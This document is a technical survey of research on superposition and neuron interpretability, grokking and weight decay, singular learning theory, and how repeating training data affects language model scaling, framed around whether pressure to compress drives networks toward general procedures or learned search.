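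The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists ways that neurons can respond to several features without those features having overlapping directions. The simplest is rotation. Suppose two neurons represent one feature by firing equally and another by moving in opposite ways. Each neuron responds to both features, but the two directions are perpendicular, so the features are not crowded and don't interfere with each other.

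Victor Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2023 that neurons can also come to represent several features by chance, even when there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own. Random starting weights can tie two features to the same neuron, and influences such as a penalty on activity or noise in the neurons can then strengthen the tie during training. Such overlaps are common even when neurons far outnumber features. If each of 1,000 features starts out attached to a random one of 10,000 neurons, about 50 pairs of features will share a neuron.

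In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, Cammarata included, had also misread the original examples. The example that introduced superposition was a circuit Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons. Cammarata now reports that no later part of the network uses that combination. The network, an image classifier called InceptionV1, also seemed to have almost no understandable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it at the same size and on the same data, using design improvements that later became standard, and could easily interpret 99 to 100% of those neurons. Since the network was no larger, a shortage of room can't have made the original neurons hard to interpret.

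According to Cammarata, language models look similar. A preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model, counted each neuron's positive and negative responses separately. Roughly 90% of these responses had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on the threshold for what counts as one job.

Other researchers reached compatible results by different methods. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, examined both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's activity about as sparsely as sparse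 autoencoders do. Sparse autoencoders are extra networks that researchers train to separate features they presume to be tangled, so this finding removes one reason to think that neurons need untangling.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied a mixture-of-experts version of Qwen with 35 billion parameters. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations among the expert neurons on each pass raised the loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one dominant role, but some had mixed roles.

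In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, researchers writing as inneratom-ai (2026) then applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed more neurons on each token, but a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The group also questioned part of the evidence from mixture-of-experts models. In two of them, expert neurons looked highly selective only on the tokens that the router had sent them, and sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. Much of the selectivity in those models therefore comes from how the router sorts tokens. The group has not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, whose router depends much less on which token it is reading.

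### Clean neurons in a crowded stream

These findings weaken the old argument that mixed neurons are a sign of limited width, but they barely affect the evidence for overlap in the residual stream. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, all of which write into a stream 5,376 dimensions wide. Even if every neuron had only one function, their output directions would have to overlap, unless nearly all of them wrote in the same few thousand directions. The 286,000 neurons that the model needs for a single token outnumber the dimensions by about 50 to 1. Some of those neurons surely reinforce one another, so there are fewer separate features than neurons, but the conclusion that the stream is crowded doesn't depend on finding mixed neurons.

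Linsefors also expects superposition in the stream and little or none among the neurons. One reason is that overlap in both places would create too much noise. Another is that a method for splitting a network's weights into working parts found fewer parts in use than there were neurons. If that holds for large models, feed-forward layers have spare neurons, but the weights of the neurons they use could still be full. When the stream is 4,000 dimensions wide, each neuron has at least 8,000 weights, half for reading the stream and half for writing to it, and a neuron with one job can use all of them to determine when it fires and what it writes.

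Cammarata's retrained image classifiers show more directly what happens when networks have less room. Across a 300-fold range of sizes, the smaller networks had neurons that covered broader categories, not combinations of unrelated things. One neuron might respond to all cars, where a larger network had separate neurons for many kinds. This is at least partly the compression that the argument from compression needs, because one neuron serves many inputs that have something in common. However, representing a broad category is very different from learning a procedure, and the evidence comes from image classifiers.

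### Packing as an alternative to sharing

A network that is short of *width* can use superposition instead of finding shared procedures. Adding one more rare feature to a crowded layer causes a little interference and requires weights to read and write it, but the feature doesn't need to have anything in common with its neighbors. In the pentagon, the network stores five unrelated features in two dimensions, and none of them helps it recover another.

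The same trick works for facts. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, showed how to write facts straight into a feed-forward layer with a formula and no training, at the best rate that information theory allows. Hebbian memory is an old idea, and its simplest form shows how such packing works. To store pairs of a key *k*ᵢ and a value *v*ᵢ, add up the products *v*ᵢ*k*ᵢᵀ into one matrix *M*. Looking up key *j*, with keys of length 1, gives

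*Mk*ⱼ = *v*ⱼ + Σ *v*ᵢ(*k*ᵢ·*k*ⱼ),

where the sum runs over the other pairs. The right answer comes back with interference from every key that overlaps with *k*ⱼ, and a network can filter the interference out if it is small. Every fact uses the same weights, but the facts remain separate entries. Garcia and colleagues can even change one without retraining. Efficient storage therefore doesn't imply a shared rule, because a well-packed lookup table is just as efficient.

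Trained networks contain modest examples of weights shared in this way. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in a Llama model that adds the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, so the same output weights serve two otherwise unrelated facts.

Computation can be packed as well, at least on a small scale. Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks to compute the absolute values of more features than they had neurons. They suggest that real networks may be noisy simulations of much larger, sparser ones. If so, a network could run many more narrow rules than expected for its width. That would favor a bundle of heuristics, as the commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* expected, over a general search. The noise Linsefors described limits this, because errors build up when a network computes with overlapping features through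 many layers.

Superposition can't add storage capacity, however. Transformers can store about 3.6 bits per parameter when trained on random strings, and that figure already includes any gain from superposition, because a network can only store such strings by packing them in. A network that is short of weights can use superposition to represent many narrow features instead of a few general ones, but it remains just as short of weights.

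## Weight decay and efficient circuits: pressure without scarcity

A network with plenty of unused capacity can still face pressure to compress. The best-studied source is weight decay, a routine part of training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Small networks trained with weight decay on arithmetic tables have memorized their examples and then, much later, replaced the memorized answers with a general rule, although they had more than enough capacity to keep them.

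### How weight decay works

The usual training algorithm, AdamW, moves each weight in the direction that reduces the loss, then subtracts γλ times the weight, where γ is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the decay. With γ = 0.001 and λ = 1, a weight loses 0.1% of its value at each step, and it halves in about 690 steps if no other updates offset the decay. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) describes λ = 0.1 as a kind of default for language models. At the same learning rate, a weight would then take ten times as long to halve.

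A weight therefore stays large only if gradient descent keeps restoring it, which happens only while the weight helps reduce the loss. Weight decay has roughly the same effect as adding a penalty on the sum of the squared weights to the loss.

### Generalizing long after memorizing

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a small transformer on a table of division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around to 0 after 96. The network saw half of the equations, with every number written as an unrelated symbol, and was tested on the other half. It answered nearly all its training equations correctly within 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalizing to the unseen half for 100,000 steps, but after about a million it answered those equations nearly perfectly. Power and colleagues called this delayed generalization grokking.

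The network could hold about ten times as many bits as it needed to store its training answers. The 4,656 answers contain at most 6.6 bits each, or about 31,000 bits in all. The network had about 400,000 parameters outside its embeddings, which could hold about 314,000 bits even at 0.785 bits per parameter, the lowest single figure from the storage experiments.

On a related task, composing permutations, weight decay more than halved the number of examples the network needed to generalize, compared with most other changes to training. When the training set covered 25 to 30% of the table, removing another 1% lengthened the median time to generalize by 40 to 50%.

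Grokking doesn't always happen. On a more complicated formula, Power and colleagues' networks only memorized their examples, even when trained on 95% of the table. *Too Big to Think* (2025) describes one long training run of a 10.6-million-parameter model on simple arithmetic. After 1.5 million steps, the model was about 98% accurate on the kinds of problems it had trained on but got none of 40 held-out problems right.

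### The rule that replaced the table

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network learns. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, showing it 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, with λ = 1. Given two numbers *a* and *b*, the trained network does the following:

1. It turns *a* into a point on a circle, at the angle 2π*ka*/113, and does the same with *b*. The whole number *k*, the frequency, sets how many times the numbers 0 to 112 wind around the circle.
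2. It combines the two points into the point for *a* + *b*, using the school identities for the sine and cosine of a sum.
3. For every possible answer *c*, it calculates the cosine of the angle for *a* + *b* − *c*. The cosine is 1 when *c* is right and less than 1 otherwise.
4. It repeats this for several frequencies, adds up the cosines for each *c*, and gives the answer with the highest total.

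With only one frequency, the right answer would score 1 and the best wrong answer 0.998. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If they all count equally, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than 2.6.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by deleting frequencies from the network's output. Deleting any one of the five raised the loss considerably, while deleting everything else lowered it by 70%.

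They could then follow the rule as it formed. For the first 1,400 epochs (complete passes through the training data), the network memorized. Over the next 8,000, it gradually came to rely on the five frequencies to answer the training examples, and the sum of squared weights fell, but accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low. That accuracy jumped between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as the network lost its memorized answers. The sudden change in test scores thus came at the end of a gradual change inside the network. Without weight decay or another form of regularization, their networks did not grok this task, and with enough training data the delay disappeared.

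### Why the general circuit is cheaper

Varma, Shah and colleagues proposed a reason for the replacement in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023). They use "circuit" to mean an internal mechanism that turns an input into a score for each possible answer. Even after a network gets every training example right, it can lower its loss by raising the right answer's score, which makes its predictions more confident. Higher scores require larger weights, but weight decay pushes weights toward zero. A circuit is efficient if it produces a high score from small weights.

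Varma and colleagues' explanation requires two circuits that both do well in training, one that memorizes and one that generalizes. The general circuit must be more efficient but slower to learn. The network learns the memorizing circuit first because that is quicker. As the general circuit develops, training keeps shifting some of the score to it, because this reduces the penalty on weights without reducing confidence. In a simulation, the researchers removed these conditions one at a time. When the general circuit was less efficient than the memorizing one, the test loss never fell. When both circuits were equally quick to learn, it fell without delay.

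The general circuit's advantage grows with the amount of training data. The memorizing circuit needs more weight to store each new example, while the general circuit already answers it correctly and doesn't have to change. Memorizing therefore takes less weight than the general rule below some critical number of examples, and more above it.

Suppose that reaching a given score on the training examples takes the general circuit a sum of squared weights of 150, however many examples there are, and takes the memorizing circuit 1 for every ten examples. The two cost the same at 1,500 examples. In Varma and colleagues' simulation, a circuit's score grows as its weights to the power 1.2, so the penalty grows faster than the score, and the cheapest way to reach a given total is to divide it between the circuits. Minimizing the penalty gives

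(general circuit's score) / (memorizing circuit's score) = (*S*_mem / *S*_gen)^1.5,

where *S*_mem and *S*_gen are the two sums of squared weights.

| Training examples | *S*_mem | *S*_gen | Share of the score from the general circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 150 | 16% |
| 1,500 | 150 | 150 | 50% |
| 3,000 | 300 | 150 | 74% |
| 6,000 | 600 | 150 | 89% |

On an unseen input, the memorizing circuit is confidently wrong, so this network answers correctly only if the general circuit outscores it, which requires more than 1,500 examples. The strength of the weight decay cancels out of the ratio, so stronger decay should not change the critical size, as long as there is some decay.

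### Losing the rule again

Varma and colleagues tested these predictions on addition modulo 113. To isolate memorization, they trained networks on random labels. These networks needed larger weights to produce a given score as the number of examples grew, while networks that had clearly learned the trigonometric rule did not. Results varied widely between runs, however, and some memorizing networks were more efficient than some general ones.

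Varma and colleagues then trained networks on all 12,769 pairs until the networks fully generalized, and continued training them on only a small subset of those pairs. The subset contained only examples the networks had already seen, all consistent with the rule. Below a certain subset size, the networks went back to memorizing, and their accuracy on the removed pairs fell almost to zero. The drop came at the same size for every strength of weight decay. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking, and they also found it on other arithmetic and permutation tasks.

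Under the theory, a network near the critical size can settle on a mixture of the two circuits. Of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 examples, at least six ended with partial generalization. One stayed at about 55% accuracy on unseen pairs for ten million epochs before it reached 100%. Varma and colleagues concede that a single critical size is an oversimplification. A network trained from scratch reached about 70% accuracy with some 2,000 examples, whereas networks that had already learned the rule kept that accuracy with 800 to 1,000. The result depends on which circuits training happens to find.

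Ungrokking shows that pressure without scarcity can work either for or against general procedures. The networks had already learned the rule and their size never changed, but they lost the rule once memorizing took smaller weights. Weight decay therefore favors a general procedure only when there are many cases to cover, just as a maze-solving program is shorter than a memorized route only if the maze is long.

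Weight decay penalizes the size of the weights, not the length of a description, a distinction that John Maxwell drew in the debate over double descent. Both quantities grow with the number of examples if a network memorizes them, but not if it learns a fixed rule. But of two general rules, the one with the shorter description may not be the one that needs smaller weights, and the argument for learned search relies on description length.

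### Learning speed as a rival to storage

Efficiency concerns the solution a network ends up with, not whether it memorizes first. Song and Ye found that networks with spare capacity do not always memorize first. They trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on half of a modular division table. Networks too small for the task failed even on the training examples. Somewhat larger ones generalized immediately, even at some sizes whose estimated capacity exceeded what was needed to store the training answers. Only still larger networks showed delayed generalization.

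To explain the gap, Song and Ye separately measured how many epochs a network of a given size takes to generalize on division and how many it takes to memorize random labels containing the same number of bits. Their fitted formula for memorization time depends only on the fraction of the network's capacity that the labels would fill. It gives about 3,100 epochs at 50%, 190 at 25%, and 37 at 10%. Doubling the size of a half-filled network thus makes memorizing 16 times faster, while the time to generalize falls by only slightly more than half. Small networks generalize first because they memorize slowly, but networks beyond a certain size memorize first.

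Across ten primes, the size at which the two times cross had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the size at which consistent grokking (a delay in all ten runs) began, but it was typically about 48% too high. In the fitted formulas, memorizing is faster only between a lower and an upper size. As the prime grows, the table has more entries to memorize, and these two sizes get closer until they meet at a prime of about 168, a rough estimate with a 95% interval from 149 to 193. Above that, the formulas predict no consistent grokking at any size. Song and Ye still found five consistent cases at 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199.

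The small networks here had room to memorize but learned the rule sooner. So when small networks generalize and large ones memorize, that does not by itself show that the small ones lacked room. Lack of room and differences in learning speed are hard to separate as explanations, because memorizing slows down long before a network is full, so capacity affects the outcome through speed. Data can therefore push a network toward a rule before the network is full. However, Song and Ye's time for generalizing may include some memorizing, and their formulas have to be refitted for each task and training recipe.

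### Simplicity without a penalty

Weight decay can't be the only cause of grokking, since Power and colleagues' best-known run, on division, grokked without it. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) traced the delay in generalization to the size of the weights, and used this to produce grokking on images, language and molecules and to eliminate it on arithmetic. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) derives grokking without weight decay in a simple model, where the delay depends on the starting weights, the strength of the pattern and the amount of data.

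Varma and colleagues respond that gradient descent probably has a similar bias, and that weight decay adds to it. One candidate is a tendency to increase the margin, the gap between the score of the right answer and that of the best wrong one. Lyu and Li showed in 2019 that, in a broad class of networks, gradient descent increases the margin relative to the size of the weights even without weight decay. This tendency is close to what Varma and colleagues call efficiency. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), other researchers later proved that the trigonometric solution to modular addition maximizes the margin. The same paper notes that different training settings can produce different mechanisms for the same task, so the bias doesn't always lead to the same algorithm.

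Singular learning theory, due to Watanabe, offers a more general argument. It starts from the fact that many settings of a network's weights can compute the same function. Take two weights, *a* and *b*, each chosen at random between −1 and 1. If the loss is *a*² + *b*², it is zero only when both weights are zero, and the chance of a loss below 0.0001 is about 0.008%. If the loss is *a*²*b*², a case that *Math for AI safety* (2026) works through, it is zero whenever either weight is zero, and the chance is 5.6%. As the threshold ε shrinks, the volume of settings with a loss below ε shrinks roughly as ε^λ. Here λ is the learning coefficient, not the weight decay setting, and it measures how many parameters the data effectively determine. It is half the number of parameters if the data determine them all, and smaller if some remain free. In the example, λ is 1 for the first loss and 1/2 for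 the second.

For a Bayesian learner, which weighs all settings of the weights by how well they explain *n* examples, the cost of a solution is approximately

*nL* + λ ln *n*,

where *L* is its average loss, and the learner favors the lowest cost. Between two solutions with the same loss, the one with the smaller λ is favored by a factor of *n* raised to the difference. With 10,000 examples and a difference of 5, the factor is 10²⁰. *Patterning* (2026) describes this as a preference for simpler solutions, and *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) applies it to grokking: the simpler solution wins as the data grow, even if both fit the training examples about equally well.

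The preference for the simpler solution weakens if the complicated one predicts better, and enough data can reverse it. Suppose the complicated solution's λ is larger by 50 but its loss is lower by 0.01 nats per example. With 10,000 examples, its total loss is 100 nats lower but its complexity penalty is 460 nats higher, so the simpler solution is still preferred. With 100,000 examples, the figures are 1,000 and 576, so the complicated solution is preferred. For a language model trained on 15 trillion tokens, a parameter that the data fix completely would be favored once it lowered the total loss by about 22 bits. The theory thus implies a penalty on complexity even without weight decay, but a useful fact can easily outweigh it. *Programs as Singularities* (2025) also cautions that terms omitted from the formula may matter.

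Gradient descent is not a Bayesian learner, and *Math for AI safety* calls it "a central open question" whether singular learning theory predicts the solutions that training selects. A small learning coefficient λ is also not the same as a short description, and *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) treats the two as separate notions of simplicity. Measuring λ cannot identify the computation behind it, as *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) points out.

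### Could a learned optimizer appear this way?

The forum post *Mesa-Optimizers via Grokking* argues that continued training under a mild penalty on complexity could lead an agent to replace a very complex memorized policy with a planner. The planning circuit might at first reproduce the memorized behavior in only a few situations. Suppose the memorized answers for those situations take 5,000 bits, the planner takes 3,000, and describing when to use it takes 500. Using the planner there saves 1,500 bits. Each further group of situations it can handle then adds only the bits needed to describe that group, so the planner keeps taking over.

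This is the compression argument of Hubinger and colleagues with a claim about timing added. It implies that spare parameters don't prevent a network from learning search, since it could memorize first and acquire search later. The post adds that the change might look sudden from outside.

The commenter LawrenceC replied that the grokking experiments don't supply such a mechanism, because their setups are "materially different" from language model training. But LawrenceC accepted the weaker claim that simple, general solutions often exist, that they work only when many parts of the network line up, and that regularization favors them once there is enough data.

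The difference in setup matters most for the jump from memorizing to planning. Varma and colleagues' explanation depends on there being only two circuits, a stored table and a complete rule, with nothing between them. They expect language modeling to involve many families of circuits, such as those for spelling, grammar and arithmetic, that vary widely in speed and efficiency. A planner would then have to be more efficient than a series of partial rules as well as a table. The experiments include no example of this, because the circuit for modular addition follows fixed steps and does no search.

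### Grokking during pretraining

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking in ten snapshots of OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts language model. They counted a training passage as memorized once its loss was low and stable. Scores on related benchmarks began to rise steadily only later, and the lag was longer for mathematics and code than for common-sense questions. After the loss had settled, the model also routed related passages through more similar sequences of experts, which suggests that it was still learning to share computations between them.

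Li and colleagues' definition of memorizing is doubtful, however. OLMoE trained on most of its text about once, and they acknowledge that the loss on a passage may settle before the model has trained on it. A low loss on text the model hasn't trained on is already a form of generalization. The similarity of expert sequences and a second routing measure both correlated with benchmark scores at 0.92 to 0.99 in absolute value, but with at most ten snapshots, any two steadily changing quantities would correlate strongly.

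Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, also criticize that study for fine-tuning the snapshots before testing them, which makes it unclear what pretraining alone had done. They instead tested grammar by checking whether a model gives a higher probability to "this sketch" than to "this sketches". They trained models of 35 to 130 million parameters on about 200 million tokens of web text and divided the test sentences by whether the key phrase had appeared word for word in that text. On five kinds of grammar, the main model reached 80% accuracy on seen phrases 100 to 900 steps before it did on unseen ones. The number of bits needed to encode the unseen phrases also fell mostly during this delay.

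The delay is far shorter than in Power and colleagues' experiment, where generalizing took about 1,000 times as long as memorizing. Muckatira and colleagues also selected their five kinds of grammar from 67, excluding those that the model learned too early or never learned well. Phrases that occur on the web probably also contain more common words, which a model would learn sooner. The paper's statistical check rules out the sizes of the two groups as the cause, but not word frequency. The main model, with 60 million parameters, also had no spare capacity by the end of training. At 3.6 bits per parameter it could hold 216 million bits, while its text carried at least 400 million at 2 bits per token. Delayed generalization is therefore not a sign of spare capacity.

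Weight decay also works differently in pretraining. In the arithmetic experiments, training loss is close to zero, so gradients are small and the decay can determine which of several perfect solutions the network ends up with. A language model's loss stays well above zero, so gradients from every batch of text keep changing the weights. *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023) concludes that weight decay is "never useful as an explicit regularizer". The paper found that in language models trained for about one pass over their text, weight decay makes training more stable and lowers the *training* loss, whereas a penalty that worked mainly by preventing memorization would raise it.

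Han and colleagues found that at 20 tokens per parameter, models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters reached their lowest loss on held-out text with a weight decay λ between 0.5 and 1.0, and values below 0.1 made little difference. At 140 tokens per parameter, a 1-billion-parameter model did best at 0.1, the lowest of the three values they compared. We would expect this if a shortage of capacity already pushed the model to compress, since the training text at that ratio holds nearly 80 times as much information as the model can store. The result would also fit D'Angelo and colleagues' view that weight decay mainly helps the optimizer.

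Weight decay still affects more than the final loss. Han and colleagues found that models trained with stronger decay overfitted their training data less and learned new tasks better in fine-tuning, sometimes even when their pretraining loss was worse. For the model trained on 140 tokens per parameter, the best weight decay for fine-tuning was 0.3, three times the best value for pretraining loss.

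## Repeated data and the return of spare capacity

The networks that grokked modular arithmetic had spare capacity because they trained on only a few thousand examples, repeated thousands of times. Language models train on most of their text once or twice, and the small dense ones have too few parameters to store it all. But new text is getting scarce while computing budgets keep growing, so developers have begun to repeat text. If they also keep enlarging their networks, the number of unique tokens per parameter will fall, and the shortage of parameters could end.

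### How much text is left

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, estimate that web text grows by about 3% a year, while the computing power developers use for pretraining grows fourfold. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, first expected high-quality text to run out around 2026. Fortune (2024) reported that the date had since moved later, after developers found better ways to use the text they had, including training on it several times. In the revised paper, Villalobos and colleagues (2024) expect developers to be using the whole public stock of text sometime between 2026 and 2032 if trends continue, with a median of 2028.

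The stock in this forecast includes an allowance for training on the same text more than once. Villalobos and colleagues started from about 510 trillion tokens on the indexed web, judged that 10 to 40% of deduplicated web text is good enough to use, and multiplied by 3 to 5 to account for the repetition. Epoch AI, the research group behind the forecast, puts the result at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Dividing 300 trillion by 3 to 5 leaves perhaps 60 to 100 trillion distinct tokens.

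They also estimated that training sets were growing 2.4-fold a year and that the largest held around 10 trillion tokens in 2024. Two more years at that pace would give 58 trillion, not far above DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's 45 trillion.

Developers mostly repeat text selectively. Beam, for example, trained on its unique text 1.7 times on average. Huang and colleagues describe several passes over the best sources as common practice, citing the reports on GPT-3, Phi-4, OLMo 3 and Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, among others. Galactica, with 120 billion parameters, trained on its data 4.25 times.

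### What a repeated token is worth

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of 10 million to 9 billion parameters, some of them for as many as 1,500 epochs. They kept the basic scaling law but replaced the number of training tokens with an effective number,

*D*′ = *U* + *U* × *R*\* × (1 − e^(−*R*/*R*\*)),

where *U* is the number of unique tokens, *R* the number of extra epochs after the first, and *R*\* a fitted constant of about 15. Each extra pass is worth a little less than the one before. Four epochs on a text count as 3.7 times as much fresh text, 16 epochs count as 10.5 times as much, and no number of epochs counts as more than 16 times. They applied a similar discount to parameters beyond the compute-optimal number.

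Repeating the data a few times barely raised the loss in these experiments. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained four times on 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than the same model trained once on 178 billion.

Later work found that *R*\* depends on the amount of unique data. Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, proved for linear regression that extra epochs help nearly as much as fresh data up to a limit, and that the limit grows with the dataset. Their language-model runs showed the same pattern. In Huang and colleagues' fitted law, *R*\* is about 15 at 100 unique tokens per parameter and grows as that ratio to the power 0.45. This gives about 8 for a dense model with Beam's 27 unique tokens per parameter and 22 for one with 260.

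Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeated tokens directly by comparing each run on repeated text with runs of the same network on fresh text. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh tokens after four or five epochs when the network trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, counting repeats, and after about ten epochs when it trained on 300 tokens per parameter.

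The form of the effective-data formula is also at fault, because it allows repeats to add little or nothing but never to raise the loss. About a quarter of Chai and Xiong's repeated runs that had a suitable comparison ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text.

### A penalty that grows with the network

Lovelace and colleagues let repetition do harm. In the simplest version of their law, the loss is

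*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/(*U*(1 + *R*))^β + *P* × *R* × *N*/*U*.

One formula for loss counts repeated tokens in full toward the data term and adds a separate overfitting penalty, which grows with the number of extra epochs *R* and the number of parameters per unique token, *N*/*U*. The experiments covered networks of 15 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens for up to 16 epochs. On the runs with repeats, the formula with one extra constant for the penalty explained 95% of the variation in loss, compared with 58% for the effective-data formula. A version with four constants, in which the penalty rises faster than in proportion to *R* and *N*, explained 99%.

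They then trained the best network under each law for 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations. The Chinchilla law, which counts every repeat as fresh text, gives a network of 700 million parameters trained for 10 epochs. Their own law gives 2.2 billion parameters and 3 epochs. The table splits each predicted loss, in nats per token, into parts calculated from their fitted constants for the four-constant version.

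| | 700 million parameters, 10 epochs | 2.2 billion parameters, 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Loss floor, *E* | 1.84 | 1.84 |
| Parameter term | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Data term | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| Overfitting penalty | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Predicted loss | 3.05 | 2.91 |
| Measured loss | 3.02 | 2.88 |
| Measured perplexity | 20.4 | 17.7 |

The larger network performed better because it was trained on each passage fewer times. The law predicted the gap between the two networks almost exactly, although the larger one has twice as many parameters as any network used to fit the law.

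Muennighoff and colleagues had instead recommended training smaller networks for more epochs. Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to the base law, which Muennighoff and colleagues had taken from the Chinchilla runs and which explained only 71% of the variation in their own single-epoch results. Refitting the base law reversed the recommendation.

Chai and Xiong's results support the form of the penalty. Across networks of 23 million to 361 million parameters, the penalty for repetition depended on the same quantity, *R* × *N*/*U*, raised to a power close to 1. But its size depends heavily on the training recipe. Lovelace and colleagues' constant *P* is 0.023 on their own runs and 0.022 on a more heavily filtered corpus, but only 0.003 on Muennighoff and colleagues' runs. In Chai and Xiong's fit, it is roughly 0.06 if a token is four bytes long. Their fit also implies that with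 500 million unique tokens the loss is lowest at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs, and that any larger training budget makes the network worse. A network of 164 million parameters is less than a tenth the size of the one that did best in the table.

In Chai and Xiong's experiments, training on one part of the corpus several times in a row before moving on to the next did far more damage than spreading the repeats across the whole run.

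### Enough room to store everything

The 2.2-billion-parameter network has almost four times the capacity it needs to store its training set. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can hold 7.9 billion bits. Its perplexity of 17.7 means that it needs about 4.1 bits to encode a token of unseen text, so its 500 million training tokens hold roughly 2.1 billion bits that it cannot predict. Even 500 million random tokens would just fit, because each token from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries at most 15 bits, for a total of 7.5 billion. The 700-million-parameter network has barely enough room for the text, with a capacity of 2.5 billion bits for 2.2 billion bits of content.

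Neither network was trained long enough to fill its spare capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed about 100 exposures to a fact to store even 1 bit per parameter, and the larger network here was trained on each passage three times. Spare capacity on this scale shows only that the network was not forced to compress.

If the law is right, the larger network had also stopped being limited by its number of parameters. Doubling its size with the same text and the same three epochs would lower the parameter term by 0.06 nats but raise the penalty by 0.22. So the parameter term of a scaling law can remain large in a network that would do worse with more parameters.

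Overfitting starts before a network can hold all its text. Chai and Xiong's best network for 500 million tokens could store about 0.6 billion bits, but the text contains at least 1 billion bits, even at 2 bits per token. The fitted penalties rise smoothly with *N*/*U*, with no threshold at the point where the network could hold all the data. We would expect this if a network starts by storing whichever passages are easiest to store.

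### Replacing scarcity with a penalty

Strong weight decay makes repetition much less harmful. When Lovelace and colleagues raised the weight decay λ from the usual 0.1 to 1.0, the constant *P* fell by about 70%, from 0.023 to 0.007. Strong decay also raises the loss when each token appears only once, so it helps only when the training compute is large for the amount of text. With 250 million unique tokens, the two settings performed equally well at about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations. At 10¹⁹ operations, strong decay reached a perplexity of 20.3, compared with 23.1 for the usual setting.

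Kim and colleagues trained networks on only 200 million tokens, with no limit on computing power. With the usual weight decay, a network of 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one of 600 million, even after they had tuned the number of epochs for each. Once they tuned the weight decay as well, every increase in size lowered the loss, and the largest networks did best at λ = 3.2, about 30 times the usual value. The 1.4-billion-parameter network had roughly five times the capacity it needed to store its text, yet it still predicted new text better than smaller ones. According to their fitted curve, however, an infinitely large network would lower the loss by only another 0.04 nats.

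When parameters are no longer scarce, a developer therefore does best by penalizing large weights, and the best penalty, or weight decay, grows with the size of the network. In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) fitted a rule in which doubling the number of parameters raises the best weight decay by about 32%, doubling the epochs raises it by 58%, and doubling the unique text lowers it by 45%. They found that with weight decay held fixed, as in Lovelace and colleagues' recipe, the lowest achievable loss on 100 million tokens begins to rise somewhere between 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ operations. Scaling the weight decay postponed the rise but did not prevent it.

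Ensembles did prevent it, at least up to the 10²⁰ operations tested. An ensemble is a group of networks, trained separately on the same text, whose predictions are averaged. Baron and colleagues found that once the computing budget was large enough for the data, training another network worked better than enlarging the existing one. Kim and colleagues found that an ensemble of three networks of 300 million parameters reached a lower loss than they projected for a single network of any size.

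These results complicate the compression argument, because an ensemble solves the same problem several times over and so is far from a compact solution. Kim and colleagues also got their best large ensembles by training each member for more epochs with less weight decay, which made each one overfit more. The members make different errors, and averaging cancels much of them. A developer with plenty of computing power and little text may therefore have a reason to put less pressure on each network to compress.

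Most of the gain can be kept without the extra parameters, though. Kim and colleagues trained a single 300-million-parameter network to imitate an ensemble of eight. It kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement and again beat their projection for a single network of any size. A network that small could evidently represent a better predictor than ordinary training found, so its size had not been limiting its performance.

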